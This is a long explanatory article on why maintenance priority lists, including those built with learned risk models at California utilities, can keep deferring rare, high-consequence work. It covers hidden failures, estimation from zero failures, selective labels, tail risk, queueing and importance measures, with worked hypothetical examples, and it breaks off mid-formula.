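# How maintenance prioritization models can defer rare, high-consequence work

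## How maintenance work is ranked, and where learned models come in

Power companies, pipeline operators and industrial plants nearly always know of more repairs than their crews can carry out. The known repairs that are still undone make up the *backlog*, and the order in which crews are to do them is the *priority list*. For decades engineers drew up these lists using fixed deadlines and hand-assigned scores. Some operators now also use machine learning. A statistical model fitted to records of past failures estimates which equipment is most likely to fail or do harm, and planners use those estimates when choosing what to repair first.

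This works best where failures are common enough to leave a long record. A utility may have records of thousands of blown fuses but none of a certain type of tower collapsing. A *rare high-consequence failure* is one with few or no recorded events that could kill people or cause very large losses. The work that prevents it is often dull, such as testing a valve or replacing a corroded bracket. If a model trained mostly on frequent failures gives that work a low score, the job can wait for years without anyone deciding to defer it. Evidence on how often this happens is patchy, and much of it concerns older scoring methods, so applying it to learned models requires inference.

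### The life of a work order

Power lines in California are a convenient example because much of the paperwork is public. Suppose an inspector for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of the north and centre of the state, finds a worn connector on a pole. The inspector's main duty, according to PG&E's *Job Aid Overhead Assessment*, is to examine the equipment and record abnormal conditions. The finding becomes an "electric corrective tag", PG&E's kind of work order.

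The California Public Utilities Commission's *Adopted Revisions to General Orders 95, 165, and 166* includes an older version of the state's rule for setting a tag's priority. That version listed the factors to weigh: where the defect is (a severe fire zone counts for more), how easily a crew can reach it, the climate, and the possible effect on customers, workers and the public. PG&E lets field staff later change the priority of any tag based on what they see on site, and the state's rule allows a crew to make a temporary repair and move the tag to a lower level.

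The tag then joins the backlog, and planners decide which tags go out to crews. In 2025 PG&E completed more than 279,000 inspections and closed more than 125,000 tags, according to its *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*. Over 65,000 of the closed tags came from the backlog on the distribution system, the lower-voltage network that serves streets and houses. No planner can keep that many jobs in mind, so planners have to rely mostly on some kind of score or class to sort them.

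Each tag leads to either a repair or a *deferral*. Deferral here means leaving a job undone past its due date, or giving it a later date or a lower priority, whether by decision or because other jobs keep moving ahead of it.

### Failures that show and failures that stay hidden

A *failure mode* is one way a piece of equipment can fail. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) gives the example of a motor driving a pump, where the windings can burn out, a bearing can seize, or the shaft or a seal can fail. Each failure mode has its own causes and needs its own maintenance task, so a single probability that the pump will fail combines failures that require different work.

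Most of those failures are obvious because the water stops. But a *protective device* does nothing until something else goes wrong, so its failure can go unnoticed. Sandoval County's *Appendix I* (2017), a guide to maintenance analysis, gives the example of a circuit breaker that operates only in a short circuit. If the breaker jams, the lights stay on and there is no immediate sign of trouble.

That is a *hidden failure*, one that nobody notices until the device is needed. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) describes two pumps running side by side, with a check valve to stop water flowing backwards. If the valve sticks open, nothing happens while both pumps run, but water flows back through it when one of them stops. Such failures are extremely common, according to the article, and its examples include turbine overspeed components and parts of emergency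 diesel generators.

Hidden failures matter for ranking because they leave little data. Unlike a seized bearing, which produces a dated record the day it seizes, a jammed breaker produces no record until a test or an accident reveals it. Engineers therefore schedule what the online Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) calls failure-finding tasks, which are meant to detect hidden functions that have already failed. On a priority list, these tasks compete with repairs to equipment that is visibly breaking down.

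Some maintenance is not worth doing. In the 1950s airlines overhauled parts at fixed intervals because they believed every part had a right age for overhaul, but they found that the overhauls often did nothing or introduced new faults. Their studies led to reliability-centred maintenance, in which engineers check whether a task would actually prevent each failure mode. According to the US Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2003), scheduled overhaul covered 339 items on the DC-8 airliner and seven on the later DC-10. A 1978 study by United Airlines for the Defense Department then gave the method more emphasis on detecting hidden failures, such as faults in devices that sit idle.

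### Three ways of making the list

**Fixed due dates.** The simplest method sorts jobs into classes and gives each class a deadline. California's rule for overhead lines has three classes, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving a Settlement Agreement That Amends Rule 18* (2018) tightened the time limits:

| Class | Meaning | Time limit set in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Immediate risk of high potential impact | Act at once |
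| Level 2 | Any other risk of at least moderate potential impact | 6 months for fire risks in the highest-threat areas; 12 months for fire risks in the next tier and for dangers to workers; 36 months otherwise (formerly 59) |
| Level 3 | Risk of low potential impact | 60 months, with exceptions (formerly no deadline) |

Before the change in the last row, a utility could re-inspect or re-evaluate a Level 3 defect as it saw fit and leave it in place indefinitely without breaking the rule. The commission had opened the case partly to consider amendments that would stop utilities from using the rule to "defer or forgo" repairs. A deadline makes it clear when a job is late, regardless of how important anyone thinks the job is. But it doesn't rank jobs within a class, so once thousands are overdue, planners need another way to choose among them.

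In expert scoring, engineers judge how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. NASA's guide uses a scale of 1 to 10 for each. Severity runs from no effect to a safety, health or environmental hazard that arrives without warning, and probability from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10 or more. Many organisations multiply two such scores to get an index. Others use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority. Risk matrices are coarse and have well-known flaws.

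Expert scoring can account for a failure that has never happened. Where there is no history, NASA's guide tells analysts to estimate from experience with similar systems. But expert scoring can also exclude such a failure. The guide says some failure modes do not warrant preventive work because their likelihood "may be remote or the effect inconsequential". Read literally, the "or" would let analysts exclude a remote catastrophe on likelihood alone. Later on the same page, NASA warns that the frequency of a failure does not indicate its consequences. A careful analyst will follow that warning, but a hurried one could use the earlier passage to justify omitting the work.

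A *risk-ranking model* scores assets or jobs by estimated risk so that planners can put them in order. A learned model infers how failure relates to its predictors from data on past failures, attributes such as age and material, weather, and sometimes sensor readings. It can score every pole in a service territory without anyone assigning scores by hand, but what it can learn depends on what the records contain. Miller and Dubrawski (2019) point out in *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* that failures may be rare or absent in the training data because maintenance crews replace safety-critical parts before they fail. Complex equipment can also develop kinds of fault that do not appear in the training data.

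In practice the three methods overlap. A California utility can use a learned model to decide which Level 2 jobs to do first, but the state still requires it to complete every one by its due date.

### Where a learned model can act

Miller and Dubrawski describe predictive maintenance as a forecast of failure risk combined with maintenance planning, and a learned model can be used in either stage. It helps to split each stage in two, because any of the four resulting parts can put a job low on the list.

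*Probability* is the usual one. PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) sets out how the company estimates wildfire risk from its overhead equipment over a fire season, June to November. A set of models first estimates the chance of an outage for each type of asset and each failure mode. A further step estimates the chance that such an outage starts a fire. The calculation is then

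risk = P(outage) × P(ignition given an outage) × consequence.

Because the terms are multiplied, a near-zero estimate for any one of them lowers the whole score. Even a pole in the most dangerous canyon in the state will score low if the model estimates almost no chance of an outage there.

PG&E also applies machine learning to *consequence*, the last term in that product. It trains the consequence model on historical and simulated fires, along with weather and terrain data. The simulations can include severe fires that are missing from the historical record at a given place.

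*Selection* turns scores into a set of jobs. At San Diego Gas & Electric, a suite of models compares alternatives for each section of line, such as burying it or covering the wire, and recommends one where the risk reduction justifies the cost. According to the *Prepared Direct Testimony of Jonathan T. Woldemariam* (2026), which the company filed with its regulator, the process starts with a screen for high-risk sections. With any such screen, sections below the cutoff never reach the detailed comparison.

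The fourth point where learned models come in is the *timetable*. A *learned scheduler* learns from data or simulation when each job should be done. In *A dynamic “predict, then optimize” preventive maintenance approach using operational intervention data*, van Staden, Deprez and Boute (2022) built a system close to this for a manufacturer that services its own machines, using records from about 4,000 contracts. Their model estimates the chance of future failures from the number of failures since the last preventive service. At regular intervals, an optimization step then decides whether to bring the next service forward to minimize the expected cost over the contract. On average, the system saved 5% compared with the existing policies.

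That scheduler only moves services earlier, but Miller and Dubrawski note that limited resources tie together the decisions for different assets. If frequently failing machines get earlier visits and the number of technicians stays the same, some other visit has to move later. It could be the visit to a device that has sat idle since its last service, because that device has no recorded failures to bring its visit forward. The study did not test that situation, so this concern is only inferred from the design.

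### Expected risk and tail risk

Most of these methods rank by *expected risk*, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average loss if it happens. *Tail risk* is the part of that risk that comes from the rarest and largest losses. Woldemariam describes it as "rare but foreseeable events at the extreme end of a probability distribution", and argues that planning around average outcomes manages wildfire risk badly because a small number of extreme fires cause the largest losses. The company has an interest in this argument because it is asking to bury 400 miles of line and cover another 200, at a capital cost of roughly $1.2 billion based on the per-mile figures in the testimony. The point about extreme fires does not depend on that request.

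A hypothetical example shows how expected risk and tail risk can rank two jobs differently. A worn transformer has a 1 in 10 chance of failing this year, at a cost of $300,000, so its expected risk is $30,000. A relief valve, which vents a vessel before the pressure bursts it, has a 1 in 50,000 chance of sticking when needed and causing a $1 billion loss, so its expected risk is $20,000. The transformer goes first by expected risk, although nearly all of the tail risk lies with the valve. If the valve's true probability is 1 in 10,000, its expected risk is $100,000 and it goes first. Nobody could tell which probability is right by counting events at one plant.

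### Losing a place without a decision

*Quiet deferral* happens when a job is repeatedly put off, though nobody rejects it or signs anything to postpone it. The job enters the backlog with a low score, and each time planners rebuild the list, every month or every year, enough other jobs score higher to use up the available crews. Suppose crews can do 500 jobs a quarter and this one ranks 700th. They finish the top 500, which moves it up to 200th, but then 550 new jobs arrive with higher scores and push it down to 750th. The job has dropped fifty places in three months, although the defect has not changed.

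Revising the model can also change the ranking. When PG&E moved from version 3 to version 4 of its model, the length of line accounting for 80% of the modelled risk in its high-fire-threat districts rose from 10,000 to 14,600 miles. PG&E said one of the main causes was the change in how it modelled consequences.

In *open deferral*, a person deliberately puts off maintenance. A manager cuts the budget and postpones a programme, or an engineer decides to run a cheap fan until it breaks, which WBDG describes as "a conscious decision". NASA's list of maintenance priorities has a sixth and lowest level, "Deferred", for work that is needed but must wait for more resources. Such choices may be bad, but someone made them and there is usually a record, so a regulator or a safety committee can ask for the reasons.

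A *missed defect* never enters the backlog, because the inspector overlooked it or no inspection took place, so no ranking method can misplace it. But a ranking model can still contribute to missed defects if it also guides inspections. PG&E uses its wildfire model to plan which assets to inspect in the coming year, and whether to inspect them from the ground or from the air. An asset with a wrongly low score could then get less inspection as well as slower repair, and a defect that better inspection would have found could stay out of the backlog.

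Accidents often involve more than one of the three, but distinguishing them matters when choosing a remedy. A bigger budget resolves many open deferrals and better inspection reduces missed defects, but a job that the scoring ranks too low can keep being deferred despite either.

### How far learned ranking is in use

There seems to be no official count of how many operators rank maintenance with learned models. The best evidence comes from operators' own filings, much of it from California, where regulators require utilities to explain their wildfire planning publicly.

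PG&E is the clearest case. It calls the wildfire model its primary risk model for prioritizing work to prevent fires from the distribution grid, and also uses the model to inform its annual plan for repair tags. Version 4 supports the company's 2026 wildfire plan, which the state's wildfire safety regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, approved in February 2026. The regulator's *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026) mentions further machine learning models, still being planned, that would assess equipment health so that crews can repair or replace equipment early. PG&E also runs separate software for choosing its investments.

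Elsewhere there is less evidence of learned models ranking maintenance work. Southern California Edison (2026) reports in a customer newsletter that it uses AI and machine learning to improve grid inspections. Inspections determine what enters the backlog, but not the order of repair. EPRI, the research institute of the electric power industry, was still comparing methods in 2025. Its *Transmission Asset Management Analytics (P34)* reports that EPRI tested AI models against its older rule-based system for power transformers and found that a hybrid of the two predicted failures better. Outside the power sector, van Staden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that servicing at fixed intervals was still the most widely applied strategy across industries.

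Even at the utilities that have gone furthest in using models, people review the results before work reaches the crews. PG&E's planners combine the scores with expert judgement, budgets, crew capacity and regulatory commitments. At San Diego Gas & Electric, risk analysts and engineers check that each recommended project is feasible. Because this kind of review starts with the models' recommendations, it can reject a poor one, but it will move up a low-ranked job only if someone has a reason to look at it.

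## Estimating the chance of a failure that has hardly ever happened

To rank a job by expected risk, a planner needs a probability of failure. The planner can get one from the plant's own repair history for a leaking pump seal, but rarely for a failure that could kill people.

### Resnikoff's conundrum

Maintenance engineers have known about this problem since at least 1978, when the mathematician H. L. Resnikoff described it as a paradox. The Reliabilityweb essay *maintenance management* quotes his argument. Critical failures can kill people, and no organization will accept deaths to get better data. Maintenance designers must therefore aim for fewer than one expected death over the asset's planned life. If they succeed, the failures they most want to study do not happen, and any data on such failures is "evidence of the failure of the maintenance program".

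Nowlan and Heap (1978) concluded in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* that actuarial analysis cannot set the age limits that matter most for safety. To plot failure probability against age, an analyst needs many failures of the same kind. But the operator has to take preventive measures after the first serious failure, so too few occur to plot the curve.

Operators have plenty of data on minor failures because these don't matter much and are allowed to happen. Reliabilityweb estimates that an average industrial operation has between five and ten thousand possible failure modes, and notes that a large plant often has only one or two assets of any type and keeps modifying them. The exception is an operator with many nearly identical items used in nearly the same way. A power company with a million poles comes close to that for rotten wood, but probably not for a rare kind of bracket on a few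 old towers.

Resnikoff's argument does not hold absolutely, because critical failures do occur and companies can share records across an industry. It also concerns only data from the failures themselves, which leaves open what planners might learn from the events that lead up to them. Still, a model based only on the failure log will have more data on minor failures than on critical ones.

### One record, several estimates

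Suppose a plant has one free crew and two possible jobs. The crew could replace a pump seal that fails with probability 0.20 a year and costs $20,000 each time, an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Or it could overhaul a relief valve. If that valve sticks when the pressure rises, the vessel bursts and the plant loses $50 million. The company has run valves of this type for 5,000 asset-years (for example, 500 valves for ten years), and no vessel has burst.

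The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to divide failures by asset-years. With zero failures in 5,000 asset-years, the estimated rate is zero, so the valve has an expected risk of $0 and ranks below every job with even one recorded failure. A program that ranks by observed rates therefore treats the valve as if it could never stick, although nobody at the plant believes that.

A more careful analyst asks how high the rate could be before the clean record became surprising. Call the yearly failure rate λ and the number of asset-years *n*. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−nλ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

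e^(−nλ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Here it gives 3/5,000, or 0.0006 a year, and an expected risk of $30,000.

That bound is pessimistic on purpose. For a single best estimate, a Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what is believable about λ before any data, and multiplies it by the chance of the data at each λ. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing the prior when the analyst has no particular opinion: make it proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine λ. For a count of failures the Fisher information is n/λ, so the prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). After zero failures, the updated distribution is proportional to

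λ^(−1/2) × e^(−nλ),

which is a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5/n. (After *k* failures the mean would be (k + 0.5)/n, as if the company had seen half a failure more than it did.) This *Jeffreys estimate* is 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001 a year, and the expected risk is $5,000.

| Estimate for the valve | Failure rate per year | Expected risk per year | Job that goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | $0 | Seal |
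| Jeffreys, median | about 1 in 22,000 | about $2,300 | Seal |
| Jeffreys, mean | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | Valve |
| Rule of three, 95% upper bound | about 1 in 1,700 | $30,000 | Valve |

The extra row is there because the Jeffreys distribution is so lopsided that its median is less than half its mean. Calculating expected risk requires the mean. But an analyst who uses the median as a "typical" value will rank the seal first, even with the same data and prior.

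Using an upper bound for the seal, as for the valve, instead of an average would make little difference to the comparison. If the seal's average of 0.20 comes from 1,000 failures in 5,000 pump-years, its upper bound is about 0.21, which raises its expected risk only to $4,200.

The two jobs rank equally when the valve's failure rate is 1 in 12,500 per year. At that rate, there would be about a 67% chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 asset-years, so the company cannot tell from its clean record whether the true rate is higher or lower. To bring the upper bound below 1 in 12,500, it would need 37,500 asset-years without a failure, which would take its 500 valves 75 years. Until then, whoever picks the estimator also picks which job goes first, probably without thinking of it as a maintenance decision.

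### Too few failures to fit

A learned model fits a formula that links failure to predictors such as age and material, rather than computing a separate rate for each asset. The formula can also be inaccurate when failures are few. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, models the logarithm of the odds of failure as a weighted sum of the predictors. King and Zeng, political scientists who studied events such as wars, showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) that the method tends to underestimate the chance of rare events when the sample is small.

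"Small" here refers to the number of failures. In the simplest version of the model, with no predictors, the estimated log-odds of failure are too low by roughly 1/(2*E*), where *E* is the expected number of failures in the data. The estimated odds are about 1% too low with 50 expected failures and about a fifth too low with two, although the approximation is rough when *E* is that low. Adding a million asset-years without failures does not change this bias.

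If the data contain no relief valve failures and the model has a separate term for relief valves, the best-fitting weight for that term tends to minus infinity, which means a failure probability of zero. In practice the software stops at a finite weight and reports a tiny probability that looks like a measurement. A well-known correction by the statistician David Firth, applied during fitting, gives essentially the Jeffreys estimate in this simple case.

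The bias is often a smaller problem than random error. In *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications*, Burnaev (2019) tried to predict engine shutdowns from the data of 32 aircraft. Shutdowns occurred on five of 34,777 flights, or about 1 in 7,000, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 3,000. Burnaev had designed a method that automatically selects warning signs by how often they precede a failure, but had to abandon it for shutdowns because such probability estimates are unreliable for rare events. Burnaev instead picked three signals by hand from reports with more than 300 parameters each, and set the alarm thresholds partly by manual search. With so many candidate signals and so few shutdowns, some signals will appear to predict shutdowns by chance.

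Other researchers change what they try to predict. Miller and Dubrawski describe a study of 19 years of inspections of swivels and valves on oil and gas equipment. Its researchers could not calculate the remaining life of most components, because most had never failed, so they instead predicted failure within the next year. Their inputs included a wear index and counts of earlier failures and inspections. The count of earlier failures is zero for any valve that has never failed, however dangerous that valve is.

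### One label for every kind of failure

When failures are scarce, modelers may group different kinds together. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which compares prediction methods on synthetic records of computer-controlled machine tools, combines four failure modes (tool wear, overheating, power failure and overstrain) into one yes-or-no target. It leaves out random failures, which could not have been predicted from the sensor data, and assigns every remaining failure a cost of $25,000. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing methods, but they would be dangerous in a real priority list because a failure without warning would have no score and a fatal one would be assigned the same cost as a worn tool.

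Suppose the seal and the relief valve are on the same pumping unit, and the log records only whether the unit failed each year. Over 5,000 unit-years, it contains about 1,000 failures, all caused by seals, with an average loss of $20,000. A model trained on this log learns what wears out seals, such as long running hours and dirty fluid, so it will give a low score to a lightly used unit with a corroded valve. If the planner multiplies that score by the average recorded loss, the calculation omits the $50 million loss from a valve failure.

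Modellers sometimes have to merge failure modes because the maintenance log doesn't distinguish them. As Miller and Dubrawski point out, a mechanic may record that an engine would not start but not that a particular valve gasket had ruptured. Building a separate model for every failure mode can also cost too much. PG&E's separate outage models avoid the most harmful merging, but each has fewer failures to learn from.

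### Pulling unusual assets towards the average

One remedy for thin data is to let assets borrow from one another. van Staden and colleagues did this for machines with little or no history by pooling records across seven classes of machine, one of them a catch-all for types that the manufacturer seldom sold. Many statistical methods go further and *shrink* each asset's own estimate towards the average of its group, more strongly the less data the asset has. A simple version is

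estimated rate = (k + m × r)/(n + m),

where *k* is the asset's own failures, *n* its own years of service, *r* the group's average rate, and *m* the number of asset-years of evidence that the average counts for.

For a valve with no failures, this is a big improvement on zero, provided that the group's average is above zero and the valve is typical of its group. But suppose ten of the company's 500 valves are in corrosive service and have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the Jeffreys estimate for the whole group. Over ten years those ten valves provide 100 asset-years, and there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the formula, with *r* at 1 in 10,000 and *m* at 5,000, gives them a rate of about 1 in 10,200 and an expected risk of $4,900, compared with a true figure of $50,000.

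Learned models often shrink estimates toward the fleet average even when nobody planned it. Both a penalty on large weights and a minimum group size in a decision tree have this effect. Statisticians like shrinkage because it usually lowers the average error across a fleet. But the remaining errors fall mostly on unusual assets, including those that are dangerous because they are unusual, such as a valve in corrosive service.

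### Maintenance that hides failures

With enough failures on record, small-sample bias becomes small and shrinkage does little harm, but maintenance still affects the record. A machine that crews always service in time never has a recorded time to failure. Miller and Dubrawski note that simple methods that train on times to failure therefore cannot use data from such a machine.

Machine learning researchers call the general problem *selective labels*. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are those that judges thought safe enough, not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes. They called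 it verification bias, and it arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

The problem of missing outcomes is worse in maintenance because the records hide it. When a defendant is jailed, an analyst can see that the outcome is missing. But when a crew overhauls a valve that would have stuck in March, that year's log shows a valve that did not fail, and a model trained on the log will treat the valve as an example of a safe one.

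A medical project from the mid-1990s shows the result. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

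The researchers' neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and nobody could tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma effect again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause. More than 1,500 of those patients had died, so these patterns were not due to a shortage of deaths in the data.

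Testing a model on held-out records does not expose the error, because the same maintenance shaped those records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to judge a new system using data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

The nearest experiment in maintenance is in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022). They took machine characteristics from more than 4,000 real service contracts and simulated failures and overhauls at every possible maintenance frequency, so they knew the outcome of each. Then they varied how strongly past maintenance depended on the type of machine. An ordinary neural network predicted well when past maintenance was random but badly when it depended strongly on machine type. A method designed to adjust for this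 dependence stayed accurate throughout. At the maintenance frequencies in the real contracts, the ordinary network's schedules cost 11% more than the ideal, and the adjusted method's cost 7% more.

That result supports the mechanism, but the failures were common and cheap, and the simulation did not give dangerous machines extra care. Neither this experiment nor the pneumonia case shows an operator's model ranking a dangerous, well-maintained asset too low, though both make that a reasonable inference.

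The adjustment also depends on assumptions that are likely to fail for critical equipment. Vanderschueren and colleagues assume that every kind of machine had some chance of receiving every level of maintenance. If a company tests every relief valve each year, it has no untested valves for comparison, and reweighting the records can't create them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* makes the similar point that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew. The data usually leave some of that knowledge out. An experienced fitter may order an overhaul because a valve sounds wrong, but the database records only the overhaul. Inspecting some assets at random would fill part of the gap, but filling the rest would mean leaving critical valves untested at random, which nobody would do.

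### What near misses, condition data and related equipment can add

Engineers can address much of this problem by recording the steps that lead to a disaster. Several things usually have to go wrong, and each can be common even if the whole sequence has never happened. Resnikoff's conundrum doesn't apply to these records because engineers can collect them without anyone dying.

In the relief valve example, suppose crews test every valve once a year and found 25 stuck in 5,000 tests. These are *near misses*, events that went part of the way to an accident. A valve that sticks at a random moment has been stuck for half a year, on average, when the test finds it, so valves spent about 0.25% of the time unable to open. Suppose also that the pressure rose high enough to need the valve 250 times, or once every 20 valve-years. The chance of a burst vessel is then 0.0025 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000 a year,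 and the expected risk is $6,250. With statistical uncertainty, the range is about $4,100 to $9,400, so the valve ranks ahead of the seal even at the low end.

By the same figures, if crews test the valves only every four years, a stuck valve stays stuck for two years on average, and the expected risk rises to $25,000. A planner deciding whether to defer the test needs that number but can't get it from the clean record of 5,000 asset-years, because crews tested all of those valves annually.

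This calculation works if crews record every stuck valve and if sticking and high pressure are independent. The second condition can easily fail, because a deposit that jams the valve might also block the outlet pipe and raise the pressure. Multiplying the two rates would then understate the risk, perhaps by a lot. Near-miss data also depend on the testing that may be deferred. If crews stop testing, they stop finding stuck valves, and a model that counts recent faults will lower the valve's score while the danger grows.

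Condition data, such as vibration readings or measurements of wall thickness, help when a failure develops slowly and somebody measures the right thing. Burnaev assumes that engines usually develop small flaws, such as cracks and leaks, before they fail. The warning also has to come early enough. Burnaev looked for signs within 20 flights of a shutdown, which may be enough for an airline that can ground a plane, but a job that waits for years in a backlog needs much longer notice. Existing monitoring does not always give even the shorter notice. When Finnair had trouble with the bleed-air systems on its Airbus fleet in 2012, the manufacturer's system warned late or not at all, according to Burnaev.

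Records from related equipment are useful when that equipment has the same failure mode, working conditions and maintenance as the asset in question. Miller and Dubrawski warn that long-lived assets become less alike as owners modify them and use them differently, and that even a new supplier of spare parts can make old records a poor guide. Pooling records also cannot make up for experience that the whole group lacks. If every plant in an industry tests its relief valves each year, combining their records gives a much better estimate for valves tested on that schedule but almost no information about a valve that has gone five years without a test.

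## From risk score to waiting time: objectives, importance measures and queues

Even if a planner gets past these difficulties and knows the true probability of every failure, work that prevents a rare disaster can still wait for years. The planner has to decide what the priority list should minimize, and some common choices give disasters little weight. The scoring method may then distort that choice. When crews are nearly always busy, a slightly low score can mean a very long wait.

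### What the list should minimize

Two hypothetical power circuits each have an expected risk of $100,000 a year. Circuit A has a 10% annual chance of a failure that costs $1 million. Circuit B has a 0.05% annual chance (1 in 2,000) of starting a fire that costs $200 million. A $50,000 repair would remove the hazard on A, and a $60,000 repair would remove it on B. A failure on A would cut off power to 1,000 customers for three hours, and a fire on B would cut off power to 5,000 for a day.

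| What the repair avoids | Circuit A | Circuit B | Repair that goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 0.1 | 0.0005 | A |
| Customer-minutes of outage per year | 18,000 | 3,600 | A |
| Expected loss per year, for each dollar spent | $2.00 | $1.67 | A |
| Average loss over the worst 1% of years | $1 million | $10 million | B |

A planner who counts failures puts A ahead by 200 to 1. Outage minutes account for the size of a failure but not the burned houses. Expected loss per dollar includes the houses, and by that measure A ranks first only because its repair is $10,000 cheaper.

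The last row is the *tail value*, the average loss over the worst stated share of outcomes. Circuit A fails one year in ten, so each of its worst 1% of years costs $1 million. Circuit B burns in only a twentieth of its worst 1% of years, but each fire costs $200 million, so the average loss over that 1% is $10 million. The comparison depends heavily on the share chosen, because over the worst 10% of years both circuits average exactly $1 million, and a planner using that share would have no reason to prefer either.

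Planners who use a learned model may choose an objective without discussing it. If the model predicts outages and they sort jobs by its output, they are ranking by failures avoided.

### For and against expected value

The main argument for expected value is consistency. Expected losses add up across assets and years, so a company that always buys the largest reduction per dollar will, in the long run, lose about as little as its budget allows. Ranking by tail value gives up some of that reduction. If circuits were ranked by losses in the worst 1% of years, circuit B would stay ahead of A until B's chance of a fire fell to 1 in 20,000. The company would then be repairing B first even though its expected loss, $10,000 a year, was a tenth of A's. If the losses are lives, the company would be accepting more deaths on average in return for fewer at once. Whether that trade is worthwhile is a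 value judgement, and engineers have no special authority to build it into a formula. California, for example, has its utilities score wildfire risk by expected value.

Minimizing expected cost can still protect against rare failures. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost for a network in the US Virgin Islands. When one pipe's failure probability was 0.0001, the policy included some repairs even at high maintenance costs, to guard against rare but severe chains of events. At higher failure probabilities, repairs disappeared from the policy at a lower maintenance cost. The calculation took the failure probability and the consequences as inputs, but planners often don't know them.

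Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that probability and outcome are not enough to rank two risks, because the ranking also depends on how the decision maker feels about each outcome. In decision theory, a payoff function represents those feelings, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Someone who dreads a $200 million loss more than 200 times as much as a $1 million loss can therefore put the larger loss first while still maximizing expected payoff.

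But the payoff functions that researchers have fitted to people's choices give large losses less than proportional weight. In one version that Wall uses, the pain of a loss grows with its size to the power 0.7. Measured from zero, a $200 million loss hurts only about 41 times as much as a $1 million loss, and A ranks nearly five times as high as B. Planners who follow their instincts may therefore give disasters even less weight than the expected-value formula does.

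The argument against relying on expected value alone is that a company benefits from long-run averages only if it survives its bad years. Suppose a utility owns 100 circuits like A and 100 like B, all failing independently. Each group has an expected loss of $10 million a year, but in each group's worst 1% of years, the A circuits cost about $19 million on average and the B circuits about $224 million. The utility might pay $19 million out of its ordinary budget, whereas $224 million could bankrupt it and leave victims without compensation. The assumption of independent failures is also optimistic, since one windstorm can hit many circuits on the same day.

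Circuit B's tail value over the worst 1% of years is proportional to its chance of a fire, so if nobody knows whether that chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000, the tail value is as uncertain as the expected risk.

A simulation points to the same difficulty. In *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty*, Baranowski and Bauer (2026) scheduled work on four invented assets over six periods, with one, two or three maintenance slots per period and five levels of error in the forecasts of remaining life. One policy minimized expected cost, and the other minimized expected cost plus half the CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst 10% of scenarios. With two or three slots and fairly accurate forecasts, the second policy cut CVaR by 13.4%. With three slots, it did so at almost no extra average cost, by moving more than half of the assets to a different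 period. With the poorest forecasts, the change in CVaR ranged from a 0.5% fall to a 0.4% rise. With one slot per period, there was little room to rearrange the work.

Forecasts are usually poorest for rare failures, so adding tail value to the objective probably helps least with the failures that most need it, unless near misses or engineering knowledge provide a usable probability. The same caution applies to models trained on tail value. It still seems worth calculating both figures, because somebody should discuss any job that ranks low on one and high on the other.

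### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers have long had to score parts that almost never fail. They model the ways an accident could happen and calculate each part's *importance* from the model. The two usual measures of importance can rate the same part very differently.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of present risk that involves the part's failure. *Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which risk would rise if the part were certain to fail. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total risk as aX + b. Here X is the part's failure probability, aX is the risk from every accident sequence that includes its failure, and b is the risk from all the others. Then

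Fussell-Vesely importance = aX/(aX + b)

risk achievement worth = (a + b)/(aX + b).

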